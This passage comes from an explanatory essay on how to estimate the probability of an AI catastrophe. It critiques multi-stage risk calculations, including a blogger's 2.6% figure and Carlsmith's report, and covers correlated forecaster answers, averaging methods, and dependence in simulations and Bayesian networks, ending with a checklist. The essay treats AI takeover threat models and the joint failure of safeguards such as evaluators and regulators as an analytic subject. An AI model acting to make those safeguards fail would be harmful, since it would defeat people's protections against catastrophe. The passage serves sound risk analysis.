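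Harms's own arithmetic needs the same scrutiny. He thinks a 60% chance of a successful shutdown is far too high, because the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about one in three. Harms is parodying the blogger's calculation, but a reader who takes the parody seriously would commit the multiple-stage fallacy. A frightening AI is easy to notice, and a coalition strong enough to defeat it could probably enforce a ban. To reach 60%, the five steps need an average conditional chance of about 90%, which is not absurd for steps so closely linked. One better reason to doubt the 60% is that governments might respond to a near miss by racing to build their own systems, which Harms considers more likely than a lasting ban.

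Harms recommends replacing the five stages with two: whether anyone builds superintelligent AI, and whether it turns out fine if they do. Two stages leave less room for double counting, but they also omit the reasons that let him find the double counting, so it would be better to publish both versions.

The blogger's 2.6% also excludes catastrophes that people deliberately use AI to cause, which the blogger separately puts at about 8%. If the two figures don't overlap, quoting only the 2.6% leaves out about three quarters of the blogger's total estimate of the risk.

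### Averaging several forecasters

Published figures often combine several people's answers, which can also hide dependence. Several reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for its six stages. Across the reviewers, 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs of stages are positive, so a reviewer who gave one stage a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too.

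If each of the 15 correlations were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, two or fewer would be negative only about 0.4% of the time. But they all come from the same small group of people, so they are far from independent. The calculation also left out one reviewer and split another's combined figures evenly between stages. It illustrates how forecasters' answers can be linked, but is weak evidence that they usually are.

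Even a solid result of this kind would be evidence about forecasters rather than events. A reviewer may give high estimates throughout because they are gloomy by temperament, which wouldn't show that one failure makes the next more likely. The correlation still matters when somebody averages the answers.

At every layer, the strong optimist from the survival stories gives failure a probability of 0.1, and the pessimist gives it 0.9. There are at least three ways to combine their estimates.

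| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average each layer, then multiply | 0.5⁴ | 0.0625 |
| Multiply each forecaster's layers, then average | (0.0001 + 0.6561)/2 | 0.328 |
| Multiply each forecaster's layers, then take the geometric mean | √(0.0001 × 0.6561) | 0.0081 |

Averaging each layer first gives the moderate optimist's view, which neither of them holds. If a reader thinks the two are equally likely to be right, the correct estimate is 0.328, the average of 0.6561 and almost zero.

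For that reader, not knowing which forecaster to trust works like the shared-cause model. The chance that the first layer fails is 0.5. If it does fail, the probability that the pessimist is right becomes 0.9, and the chance that the next layer fails rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The forecasters' disagreement therefore makes the layers dependent for the reader, even though each forecaster gave the same figure for every layer.

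The geometric mean multiplies the two totals and takes the square root. It keeps one very high answer from dominating the result, which some people want, but it gives very low answers a lot of influence. If the optimist lowered each 0.1 to 0.01, the ordinary average would still be 0.328, while the geometric mean would fall from 0.0081 to 0.00008.

The geometric mean also hides whether the forecasters' answers were correlated. If the answers are shuffled so that each layer's figure comes from a randomly chosen forecaster, the geometric mean of the totals stays at 0.0081, while the ordinary average drops from 0.328 to 0.0625 because the shuffling breaks up the pessimist's run of high numbers.

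*Dissolving AI Risk* estimated the risk at 1.6%. Critics question both how it handled the correlations between stages and whether a geometric mean was the right summary. We can't tell from the example of the two forecasters how far the 1.6% would move, because real forecasters disagree less neatly. But the example does show that the same answers can yield totals 40 times apart, so anyone who quotes the 1.6% should also say how the essay combined its inputs.

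### Simulations and networks

The same questions apply to more formal methods of AI risk assessment, such as the probabilistic framework of Wisakanto and others or the risk models of the organisation SaferAI. A formal method can represent dependence well, but only if its user includes it in the model.

Many models run a simulation that draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The estimate can depend on whether the program draws the inputs separately. In the warning-shot example, each of the four safeguards fails with probability 0.1 or 0.3. A program that draws a value for each safeguard separately gets an average of 0.0016, which treats the safeguards as independent, while one that uses a single draw for all four gets the correct 0.0041. Both simulations produce a range of results, so a wide range does not show that the model has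 allowed for dependence.

Other models use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each event to the events it affects. Such a network can represent both common causes and direct influence, so it suits linked safeguards. The missing arrows deserve as much attention as the ones drawn. If no arrow joins the evaluator to the regulator and no common cause points to both, the software multiplies their failure probabilities to get the chance that both fail, however carefully experts chose those probabilities.

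A reader can test either kind of model by asking the modelers for one more number, the regulator's failure probability in cases where the evaluator has failed. If it equals the regulator's overall failure probability, the model treats the two failures as independent, however it is described.

### A checklist for any estimate

1. Write down what the number covers: the kind of catastrophe, the period and the causes it leaves out.
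2. Redo the multiplication, and check whether each figure is a chance of failure or a chance of success.
3. Read the reasons given for each stage and cross out any that an earlier failure has already ruled out. If few are left, the figure for that stage is probably not conditional.
4. Merge neighbouring stages and see whether the combined figure is still believable.
5. Look for a developer, regulator, government or AI tool that plays a part in more than one stage.
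6. Find the smallest failure probability on the list. If the figures are really separate ones, the total could be as high as that. Then try one plausible common cause and see how far the total moves.
7. Ask what could save people that isn't on the list, and what could harm them even if one of the listed protections worked.
8. If the number combines several people's answers, find out whether somebody averaged them before or after multiplying, and with which kind of mean.
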